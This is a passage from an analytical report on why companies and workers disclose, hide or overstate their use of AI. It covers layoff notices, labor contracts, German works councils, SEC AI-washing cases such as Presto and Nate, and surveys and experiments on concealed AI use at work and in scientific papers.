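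The comparable federal proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require businesses and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither chamber appears to have passed its version. Unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

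### Bargaining over new technology

Unions can sometimes get information that a state form does not provide. Unionized private employers in the United States must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on its workers. The Court expressly left open how this applies to automation. A union may therefore have no say in whether a company adopts AI, but it can negotiate over severance, transfers and retraining. The company generally has to supply the information the union needs for those negotiations.

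An employer that names AI as the cause of a layoff can expect requests for details about the system and the company's plans for it. Blaming a weak economy may avoid some of those requests, but the employer must still negotiate over the effects of the layoff, whatever its cause. This duty covers few workplaces, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

The incentive is stronger when a contract requires extra pay for workers replaced by technology. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won contracts with large casino companies that provide $2,000 in severance for each year worked if technology eliminates a job. A bartender with 15 years' service would get $30,000. A casino could try to save that money by blaming the layoff on slow business. But bartenders would notice a machine mixing drinks, and the union could take the case to an arbitrator,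 so a false explanation is much more likely to be exposed than a false answer to the checkbox on New York's layoff notices.

A rule that forbids AI-related layoffs gives an employer an even stronger motive to name another cause. Walker, writing for a New York public employees' union, describes a bill the union supported that would extend state agency workers' protections against layoffs and displacement to workers at the state university, local school districts and municipalities. An agency under such a rule can still cut jobs for budget reasons, so the stated reason may decide whether the layoff is lawful.

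Some labor contracts require employers to give notice before they introduce AI. The news organization Politico had agreed to give its journalists' union 60 days' notice of technology that would significantly affect their work. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products, one that published live summaries of political events and one that wrote reports for subscribers. Earlier that year the performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*, alleging that the employer had not given the union notice or bargained with it.

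Both disputes concerned AI output that customers could see or hear. If Politico had used AI only to draft internal research notes, the union might never have found out. Notice clauses therefore encourage openness mainly about visible uses of AI, though a worker who sees a hidden use can report it to the union.

### What studios must tell screenwriters

After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won one of the most direct disclosure rules in any labor agreement. Hollywood studios must tell writers if any material they give them was wholly or partly generated by AI. Writers need the studio's consent to use AI, and studios cannot force them to use it.

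The pay rules give studios a reason to break the clause, because a writer usually earns more for an original script than for revising someone else's. The agreement does not treat AI output as literary material, so a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit. But if the fee were, hypothetically, $150,000 for a new screenplay and $60,000 for a rewrite, a studio could save $90,000 by passing off an AI draft as a person's work, which the clause forbids.

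The deception would be hard to keep up, because the studio has to tell the Guild and the participating writers who worked on a script before it settles the screen credits. It would need to invent a human author or persuade someone to pose as one. A smaller use would be easier to hide, such as a two-page story outline that an executive generated with AI and presented as their own notes. No arbitration over a failure to disclose AI material appears to be public. Studios may be complying, or writers may not suspect AI and so have no reason to complain.

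The writer has the opposite incentive, because under the agreement a writer who can show that a draft came from AI gains pay and credit. New York's checkbox creates no such incentive for laid-off workers, who get nothing extra if the employer admits that AI was the cause.

### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council, which represents them within the company and is legally separate from a union. Since 2021 the Works Constitution Act has expressly required employers to inform the council in good time when they plan to use AI in work processes. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer normally pays.

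The fine for withholding this information is at most €10,000, which would hardly deter a large company. The council must also approve technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, and it can ask a court to stop the use of a system introduced without its agreement. This is a stronger deterrent, because a company that hides such a system may have to switch it off after reorganizing work around it.

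German law also gives employers less reason to misstate the cause of a large layoff. A company with more than 20 employees generally has to negotiate with its works council over compensation for affected workers. This requirement applies whether the company blames AI or falling sales, so hiding AI's role would not usually save it money.

The approval right does not cover every use of AI at work. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court reasoned that the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts and so could not use the software to monitor them. A German employer can thus avoid needing the council's approval by having employees use their own accounts, and it then has no logs showing how much of the work ChatGPT did.

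## Securities law and the pressure to overstate AI use

An employer that leaves the automation box blank on a layoff notice may still tell shareholders that AI is transforming its business. Some companies even claim to have AI that they don't. Regulators call this AI washing, after "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

### Why investors and customers pay for automation

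Suppose a start-up charges shoppers $1 to complete an online purchase. If it pays a worker 80 cents to do it, it keeps 20 cents, and ten million purchases a year bring in $2 million before other costs. If software does the job for 5 cents, the same purchases bring in $9.5 million. An investor who values the company at ten times that amount would value it at $20 million in the first case and $95 million in the second. This invented example shows why a founder might exaggerate the share of work that AI does, and the investor couldn't tell the difference by looking at the app.

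Customers can reward such claims too. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 39 completed copies of a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments use to vet AI suppliers. It also drew on interviews with 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing, while legal risk and competition limited what they were willing to share. The coalition that created the form mainly checks whether the answers are complete, so a supplier can promote its AI and leave out the details in the same document.

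### What securities law forbids

American securities law forbids companies from raising money with false or misleading statements about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. The rule applies to a start-up selling shares to a few venture capital funds as well as to a company listed on a stock exchange.

Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, requires proof of intent or at least recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, can also use section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. But someone who accuses a patent applicant of inequitable conduct has to prove a specific intent to deceive. A careless exaggeration of AI's role to investors is therefore easier to punish than a careless understatement to the patent office.

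Companies still have some room to exaggerate. Courts usually treat vague praise, such as "we are an AI-first company", as too general to mislead anyone. In private lawsuits, listed companies also get some protection for predictions that come with meaningful warnings, so "AI will handle most of our claims by 2028" is safer than "AI handles most of our claims".

Staying silent is often safer still. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading. A software company that never discusses who writes its code would be hard to sue under that provision. But securities law can punish a company for understating AI's role as well as for overstating it. If a company tells investors that its engineers wrote a valuable program, when AI wrote nearly all of it and the copyright is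 doubtful, it may have told a misleading half-truth.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers over claims about AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but according to the SEC, it did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

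Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that new technologies can create "buzz from investors" as well as false claims. These were simple cases because the SEC found that each firm had advertised something it did not have. It is harder to judge a company that has a working AI product but misstates how much of the work the product does.

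### Presto's automation rate

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes two kinds of misleading statement about the product. Until September 2022, Presto called the product's speech recognition its own technology, although another company owned and operated all of it. Presto then began installing its own version and told investors in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order-taking.

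In the first version of Presto's own system, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto had nevertheless told investors that the system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. That rate counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the workers abroad. In December 2023, after learning of the investigation, Presto said that the rate averaged 85% for its own technology, and that people abroad entered every order at most locations. An investor who took "non-intervention" to mean that no person was involved would have thought the system was highly automated, when at most restaurants it could not complete any order alone.

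In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues not to speak of an "automation rate" to customers, because the term wrongly implied that nobody was supervising the system. Three months later, Presto still claimed "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer in an investor presentation. That month another executive objected that Presto was not telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

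Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, notes that the settlement was non-monetary. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law and said it had considered the company's financial condition. Investors had put about $65 million into two private share sales while Presto was making the misleading statements, though not necessarily all of it because of AI. A fine does little to deter a company that expects either to succeed or to run out of money.

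### The criminal case against Nate's founder

Prosecutors can also charge executives personally. Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app promised to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced his indictment in April 2025 in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. According to the announcement, Saniger told investors that AI made the purchases "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. He raised more than $40 million.

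The indictment alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate and told people it was a trade secret. Another company might use the same excuse to hide how much of its work AI does, so someone who hears only that a company's automation figures are confidential can't tell whether AI does more or less of the work than they assume.

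Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC has filed a parallel civil case. He has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's analysis, calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The court had set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5, so a verdict is probably still some way off. Until there is one, settlements in which nobody contested the SEC's theory will largely define the limits of liability for AI washing.

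### Enforcement in 2026

The SEC has been bringing fewer cases of all kinds. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement actions fell about 40%, from 583 in fiscal year 2024 to 348 in fiscal year 2026. But the SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases, and fraud against investors remains one of their priorities.

*US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Investors were worried about an AI bubble and circular deals, so this scrutiny may have more to do with companies' finances than with whether people or AI do their work. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* says the agency's lawyers are also looking for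 companies that fail to properly disclose their own use of AI.

Not every case against an AI company is about AI washing. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes an August settlement with a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI products. The charges concerned its revenue projections, valuation and supposed customers, not how much work AI did. Quinn Emanuel cites a Cornerstone Research count of private AI-related securities class actions, which rose from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The category is broad, and the count does not show how many of the lawsuits were about exaggerated automation.

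Employees who know that their company gave investors a false automation rate have a financial reason to report it to the SEC. The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2026, according to WilmerHale, an average of about $2.4 million each. An engineer who knows that a copyright or patent application leaves out AI's role can expect no comparable reward from the Copyright Office or the USPTO. This difference probably makes exaggerations to investors more likely to be exposed, so the larger number of public AI-washing cases is weak evidence that companies overstate AI's role more often than they understate it.

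### Risk warnings in annual reports

Most listed companies must use their annual reports to describe the material risks of investing in them. One possible risk is that nobody owns the copyright in what their AI systems produce. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Is your company approaching AI intelligently* (2024), a law firm's review of companies' AI risk disclosures, lists uncertainty over rights in AI output. Carlton Fields' *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* says that businesses are giving up copyright protection, "knowingly or not", for the speed of AI coding.

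A warning of this kind can reveal very little about how much a company uses AI. Suppose an annual report includes this warning: "If we use AI tools to write software, we may be unable to protect the resulting code." It could come from a company where three engineers are trying out a chatbot or from one where AI writes 90% of the code.

However, that wording is legally riskier for the second company. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning about something that *may* happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. A company that already relies heavily on AI-written code therefore has a reason to say so, at least if doubt about the code's copyright would matter to investors.

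The warning can also hurt the company if it later has to defend an inaccurate copyright registration. A claim that it misunderstood the law is less believable if its own annual report warned that AI-generated code may not be protectable.

SEC rules do not specifically require companies to report how much of their work AI does. In June 2024 SEC staff said that existing rules could cover material information about AI, and that they would look for a reasonable basis for companies' claims, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee criticized a "lack of consistency" in companies' disclosures. The committee recommended that companies define what they mean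 by AI and report on important uses, including internal ones.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, rejected the idea while the committee was still considering it. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his view that the rules already require companies to disclose AI use if it is material. Each company is therefore the first to judge whether its AI use is important enough to mention.

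### What counts of AI disclosures measure

Companies mention AI in their annual reports far more often than they did a few years ago. Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, searched the annual reports of the Fortune 500 in 2024 and found that 281 companies named AI as a risk, up from 49 in 2022. Only 33 of the 108 that discussed generative AI described it as an opportunity. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

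Both studies measure whether a company names AI as a risk, not how much work AI does. A retailer worried about deepfakes of its chief executive counts the same as a software company that no longer writes code by hand. The risk can come entirely from other people's AI, such as a competitor's chatbot or a hacker's tools.

Some of the increase from 12% to 72% surely reflects wider adoption of AI, but lawyers also copy useful warnings from other companies' reports, so the number of companies using AI didn't necessarily grow sixfold. Adding a warning takes almost no effort and may help if investors later sue over a loss they say they were never warned about. Securities law therefore encourages companies to mention AI, though only in general terms.

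### When one company makes both kinds of claim

A company can have reason to emphasize AI's work to investors and human work to a government office. Suppose AI wrote 90,000 of the 100,000 lines in a publicly traded software company's program. Its chief executive can tell investors that AI wrote 90% of the code. In its copyright application, the company can claim the other 10,000 lines and the way its engineers arranged the whole program, and disclaim the rest. Both statements are accurate, and they conflict only if the company tells the Copyright Office that its engineers wrote all 100,000 lines.

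An opponent can use a conflict like that in court, whether the manager was originally speaking to investors or to an agency. A developer sued over the Claude Code leak could use Boris Cherny's posts in the same way. Many of these statements are easy to find, because the SEC publishes annual reports online and the USPTO publishes most patent applications after 18 months. Statements to other agencies can become public later, as Amazon's letter to the labor board about automatic firings did.

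The opponent still has to show that the two statements are about the same thing. "AI writes 90% of our code" may describe one month's work across the whole company, while a copyright registration covers a single program from an earlier year. The comparison is even harder for patents, because a drug company can say both that AI screened ten million molecules and that a chemist conceived the one it is patenting.

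A company that clearly contradicts itself in statements to two agencies can lose the right to enforce a patent. Belcher Pharmaceuticals wanted the Food and Drug Administration to approve its epinephrine injection quickly, so it told the agency that the product's acidity range was an old one. It then told the patent office that the same range was a critical discovery, and withheld evidence of earlier products. In 2021 the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that this was inequitable conduct, which made the patent unenforceable. The case didn't involve AI, but a company that credits an AI system with an invention in one filing and a scientist in another could face the same argument.

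Among the AI-washing cases, the one against Presto comes closest to depending on such a conflict. The SEC cited the executives' discussion of what to tell customers as evidence that they knew the terms they used with investors could mislead. But the case did not depend on a contradiction between two official filings, and both customers and investors would have wanted to hear that the system was highly automated.

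A public claim about AI can also discourage a company from understating AI's role elsewhere. In the break-even model with H = 100, D = 30 and S = 40, understating is the better choice if the chance of exposure is below 0.5. Suppose the chance is normally 0.1, but rises to 0.6 once the chief executive tells investors that AI wrote the program. Understating would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40, or 16, which is less than the 30 the company gets by being honest. The company could avoid raising the chance of exposure by being vague with investors, but it would give up some of the benefit of impressing them.

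The legal incentive to hide AI use varies with the area of law and with how a firm is funded. Copyright and patent law can reward a firm for understating AI's role, while securities law mainly punishes false claims and leaves firms considerable room to stay silent. A start-up raising funds, or a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has been since it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), may gain more from being open about AI, or even from exaggerating its use, than it could lose in copyright protection. A family-owned publisher that sells books and has no outside investors faces little of that pressure, so the law is much more likely to lead it to hide its use of AI.

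## Surveys and experiments on concealed AI use

A company that describes its use of AI to investors or the Copyright Office often has to rely on what its employees say about how they work. Many employees admit hiding their use of AI. The law may have little to do with this concealment, since employees usually don't own the rights in work they do for an employer.

### How many employees hide AI use

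*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is one of the largest surveys on the subject. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page). Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had done so in ways that were not transparent.

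The 57% figure combines answers to two questions, about how often people had avoided revealing that they used AI tools in their work and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. It includes everyone who gave any answer except "never". Only about 40% said they did these things at least sometimes.

"Avoided revealing" is also broad enough to cover both an analyst who lied to a manager about who wrote a forecast and one who didn't mention that a chatbot had shortened an email. The survey therefore shows that most employees who use AI have concealed their use at some point, but not how much of their AI-assisted work they conceal. KPMG, whose member firms sell advice on managing AI, helped to fund the survey, though the university team conducted it independently.

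Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* suggests much more openness than Melbourne's earlier survey. Nearly 80% of the 1,006 American office workers the software company surveyed in spring 2026 said they were entirely open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. Atlassian sells AI products for the workplace and benefits if people see AI use as normal. Both results could still be right, because someone who usually tells the boss about using AI but once kept quiet could count as open in Atlassian's survey and as non-transparent in Melbourne's. Workers may also have become more open in the year or so between the surveys.

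### What indirect questions find

Both surveys relied on people admitting to something that might embarrass them. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this may have made their figures too low, even though the survey was anonymous.

A list experiment measures sensitive behavior without requiring anyone to admit to it individually. Researchers randomly split people into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to cheat." Each person reports only how many of the statements are true. If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second group's is 1.34, about 14% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who they were.

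Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with undergraduates in Vietnam. Their estimate of cheating with AI was almost three times what students admitted when asked directly.

In *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in 2026, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that 90% of their peers did. Imas told Chicago Booth Review, in *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, that students typically estimated their peers used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one.

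If students knew their peers' habits and were honest about their own, the two figures should be similar. The researchers asked other undergraduates to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame and worries about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. But KQED notes that students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. A student who sees ten classmates with ChatGPT open may not notice the twenty who aren't using it. The 30-point gap therefore does not reliably measure how many students conceal AI use.

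The most informative comparison between asking directly and using a list experiment is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study surveyed 2,500 people in July 2026 who earn money by taking part in research on the platform Prolific, where a participant who lets a chatbot answer may spoil the data. Asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave 14.2%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

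Unlike the Vietnamese students, these workers did not seem to be hiding much AI use. But Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched the times of their chats with their Prolific records. Of these people, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study.

About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of them had also used it on a study, that would be 43% of everyone surveyed, or three times the list experiment's estimate. But the two groups differed in other ways, and the 408 workers had submitted an average of nearly 1,750 studies each. A single chat that a worker forgot or the researchers' software misclassified would be enough to put that worker among the 68.4%. A list experiment can reduce embarrassment about admitting AI use but doesn't help people remember what they did two years ago.

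Estimates of AI use also depend on whether a study counts people or pieces of work. In the histories, ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions it contributed to.

### How people judge AI users

Several experiments suggest that people are right to expect to be judged for using AI. Schilke and Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, so an investor who likes automated products may still dislike automated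 advertising.

Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose would not necessarily protect those who obey it from losing trust.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. This gives people a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. If disclosure lowers trust in an employee by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24, silence lowers it by 24*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of exposure. Silence is then the better choice whenever *p* is below 16/24, or about 0.67. The larger penalty for exposure therefore gives an employee little reason to disclose AI use in a memo that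 nobody will check.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to people's impressions that someone who disclosed AI use was working in an unusual way, was less committed to the job and was less authentic. The researchers warn that this reaction can encourage concealment and penalize people who follow disclosure rules, even if their work is just as good.

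Colleagues can also judge people harshly for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, each described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Compared with the dashboard group, those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

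In the second experiment, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. They rated those with AI help as lazier and less competent than the others. The employees' age, gender and occupation did not affect these ratings.

In the third experiment, 1,718 participants acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, AI users were no longer at a disadvantage when the job was digital and AI was clearly useful for it.

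These participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for a colleague who already has a reputation for hard work. But experts reviewing actual work show a similar bias. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

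Patients react the same way, though they have no professional rivalry with doctors. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. News readers may be more tolerant. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, an experiment on AI use in news writing, found that some disclosures did not reduce trust, and about two-thirds of its participants preferred a detailed disclosure.

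Workplace culture seems to strongly affect how people judge those who use AI at work. In an experiment by Atlassian, 961 office workers evaluated the same email, and some of them read that its writer had used AI. Those who read this were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for an important project. Among participants whose workplaces celebrated AI use, the impression that the writer was lazy almost disappeared. Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces at random, so those participants may have liked AI more to begin with. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will fade as AI becomes more common.

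### Undeclared AI use in scientific papers

Researchers can study concealment in scientific papers without surveys, because the texts are public and many journals require authors to declare AI use. *Perceptions and Detection of AI Use in Manuscript Preparation for Academic Journals* (2023) lists disclosure as mandatory at *Science* and Elsevier by November 2023, but voluntary at Springer Nature.

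He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals, 70% of which had an AI policy. Use of AI writing tools grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu also analyzed the full text of 164,000 publications. Of the 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

Researchers estimate the true level of AI use mainly from changes in vocabulary. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". Suppose that, based on earlier trends, 20% of abstracts should contain at least one word from such a list, but 33% do. AI then probably helped to write at least 13% of them. This is a minimum because AI can write an abstract without using any of the words. Kobak's team estimated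 that AI had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

Weixin Liang and colleagues treated a large set of papers as a mixture of human and AI text, each with its own typical word frequencies, and calculated which proportions fit best. They estimated that AI text made up roughly a fifth of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024.

Neither method can show whether a particular author used AI. Some of the increase in "delves" may also come from people picking up the word from AI text they have read. But comparing the same field before and after ChatGPT's release reduces the common problem of mistaking non-native speakers' writing for AI text, because any resemblance that existed before the release is already part of the baseline.

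Detectors that classify papers one at a time have a more serious problem with false positives. Let *F* be the share of papers that a detector flags, *s* the share of AI-written papers it catches, and *f* the share of human papers it wrongly flags. The true share of AI-written papers is then

(*F* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If a detector flags 20% of papers, catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, the true share of AI-written papers is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. That share falls to about 14% if the detector wrongly flags 10% of human papers, and to zero if it wrongly flags 20%, in which case every flagged paper could be human work. The error rate also varies between groups of writers, a particular worry here because He and Bu found some of the fastest growth in countries where English is not the main language.

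Even if Kobak's cautious estimate of 13.5% applied to the 75,000 papers, AI would have helped to write about 10,000 of them, and fewer than 1% of those would have included a disclosure.

Non-disclosure in the other 99% did not necessarily break a rule, because many journals exempt light editing. Springer Nature does not ask authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, and Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar and spelling. A chatbot can leave the same telltale words when it polishes an abstract as when it writes one. If 90% of the 10,000 papers had only exempt editing, about 1,000 needed a declaration, and fewer than 8% of those had one. If 99% had only exempt editing, just 100 needed a declaration, and most of those had one. The actual share with only exempt editing is unknown.

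The disclosure rate also depends on where researchers look. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a rate of 1.5% for medical manuscripts, well above He and Bu's 0.1%. Authors may tell an editor about AI use when they submit a manuscript but not mention it in the published paper.

Loi (2026) argues in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* that scholars can understate AI's role without intending to deceive anyone. An author who developed an argument in long exchanges with a chatbot and later rewrote every sentence may remember the rewriting and treat the exchanges as mere preparation. Authors may also conclude that their own use was minor by comparing themselves with someone who accepts whatever the chatbot writes. Loi thinks the pressure to understate AI's role is strongest for an author's most important work, since any stigma will last for years.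 His argument is theoretical, and he has no data to test it.

Copyright is unlikely to explain much of this nondisclosure. Scientists earn little from controlling copies of their papers, and many sign their rights over to a publisher or let anyone reuse the text. They depend far more on the opinions of reviewers and hiring committees. This suggests that disclosure can be very rare even where authors have almost no legal reason to hide AI use. Low disclosure in other fields, such as the handful of AI declarations at Canada's Federal Court, is therefore weaker evidence of a legal motive.

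### Why a company's own count can be too low

If employees conceal their AI use, a company's figures can be wrong even when its managers are honest. For example, if employees use AI for 60% of the company's reports but mention it in only half of those cases, a manager who adds up what they say will conclude that AI contributed to 30% of them.

A company's computer logs may not show how much its employees use AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI rely on free public tools such as ChatGPT rather than tools their employer provides. An employee who pastes a draft into a personal account with one of these tools leaves no record in the company's AI system.

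A survey's error can be much larger for the amount of AI-assisted work than for the number of people using AI. In a company where 1,000 employees produce 1,000 AI-assisted documents and AI use is as concentrated as it was on Prolific, the 50 heaviest users would account for about 640 of the documents. If only those 50 did not report their AI use, a survey would miss 5% of the staff but about 64% of the AI-assisted documents.

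An honest error of this kind does not by itself endanger a copyright certificate, so a company has little reason to investigate its employees' AI use before registering a work. Good faith helps less if no person conceived a patented invention, or if a seller has promised a buyer without qualification that people wrote the software.

Errors can go in the other direction where managers reward AI use. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. Molly Sands, who heads the Atlassian team that ran the email experiment, says that people in her part of the technology industry have to explain themselves if they *don't* use AI. An employee in such a company might credit AI with work they mostly did themselves, which would make the company's count of work done by AI too high.

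### How much concealment the law explains

The experiments are the best evidence that people conceal AI use to protect their reputations. They also suggest that job security matters, because participants in Reif's first experiment expected to look easier to replace if they used AI. Coworkers' reactions may have practical effects too, since *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people were less inclined to help colleagues who worked with AI.

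Employer bans are a third motive, but the evidence is less direct. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees in organizations that had banned generative AI reported behavior such as uploading company information to public AI tools, compared with 33% in organizations without a policy. Anyone who uses a forbidden tool has an obvious reason to hide it. The figures don't show that bans cause the behavior, because employers may introduce a ban after discovering that their staff are already misusing AI.

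None of these surveys and experiments estimates what share of concealment comes from legal rules. For ordinary employees the direct effect is probably small, since it is usually the employer that gains or loses a copyright. The indirect effect may be larger. If a company bans public chatbots to protect its trade secrets, and an employee then hides using one, the law is part of the reason, but in a survey the employee would probably give company policy as the reason.

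The surveys covered individuals' own habits, so they don't measure how often companies understate AI's role in official documents. Companies may behave differently, because a manager who signs a copyright application or a layoff notice often has legal advice and has more to gain from the wording than an employee who drafts a memo.

Reputation can add to a company's legal incentive to understate AI's role. In the break-even model with H = 100, D = 30 and S = 40, understating that role benefits the company if the chance of exposure is below 0.5. If disclosure also reduces trust, lowering D by 10 to 20, the threshold rises to 80/140, or about 0.57. But Schilke and Reimann found that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does. If that damage adds 15 to S, raising it to 55, the threshold falls to 80/155, or about 0.52. With these invented numbers, the two effects on reputation nearly cancel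 out.

An experiment could separate the legal motive from the others. Researchers might hire freelance illustrators, let them use AI, and ask them to describe how they made each picture. They would first tell a randomly chosen half that only the human-made parts can be copyrighted. If that half reported less AI use than the software logged, and the other half did not, the difference would measure the effect of the rule. No study of this kind appears to exist.

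## What outsiders can learn about the automation of AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze results. AI research automation is the share of this work that AI systems do. It affects how fast AI improves and how much of the process people still check.

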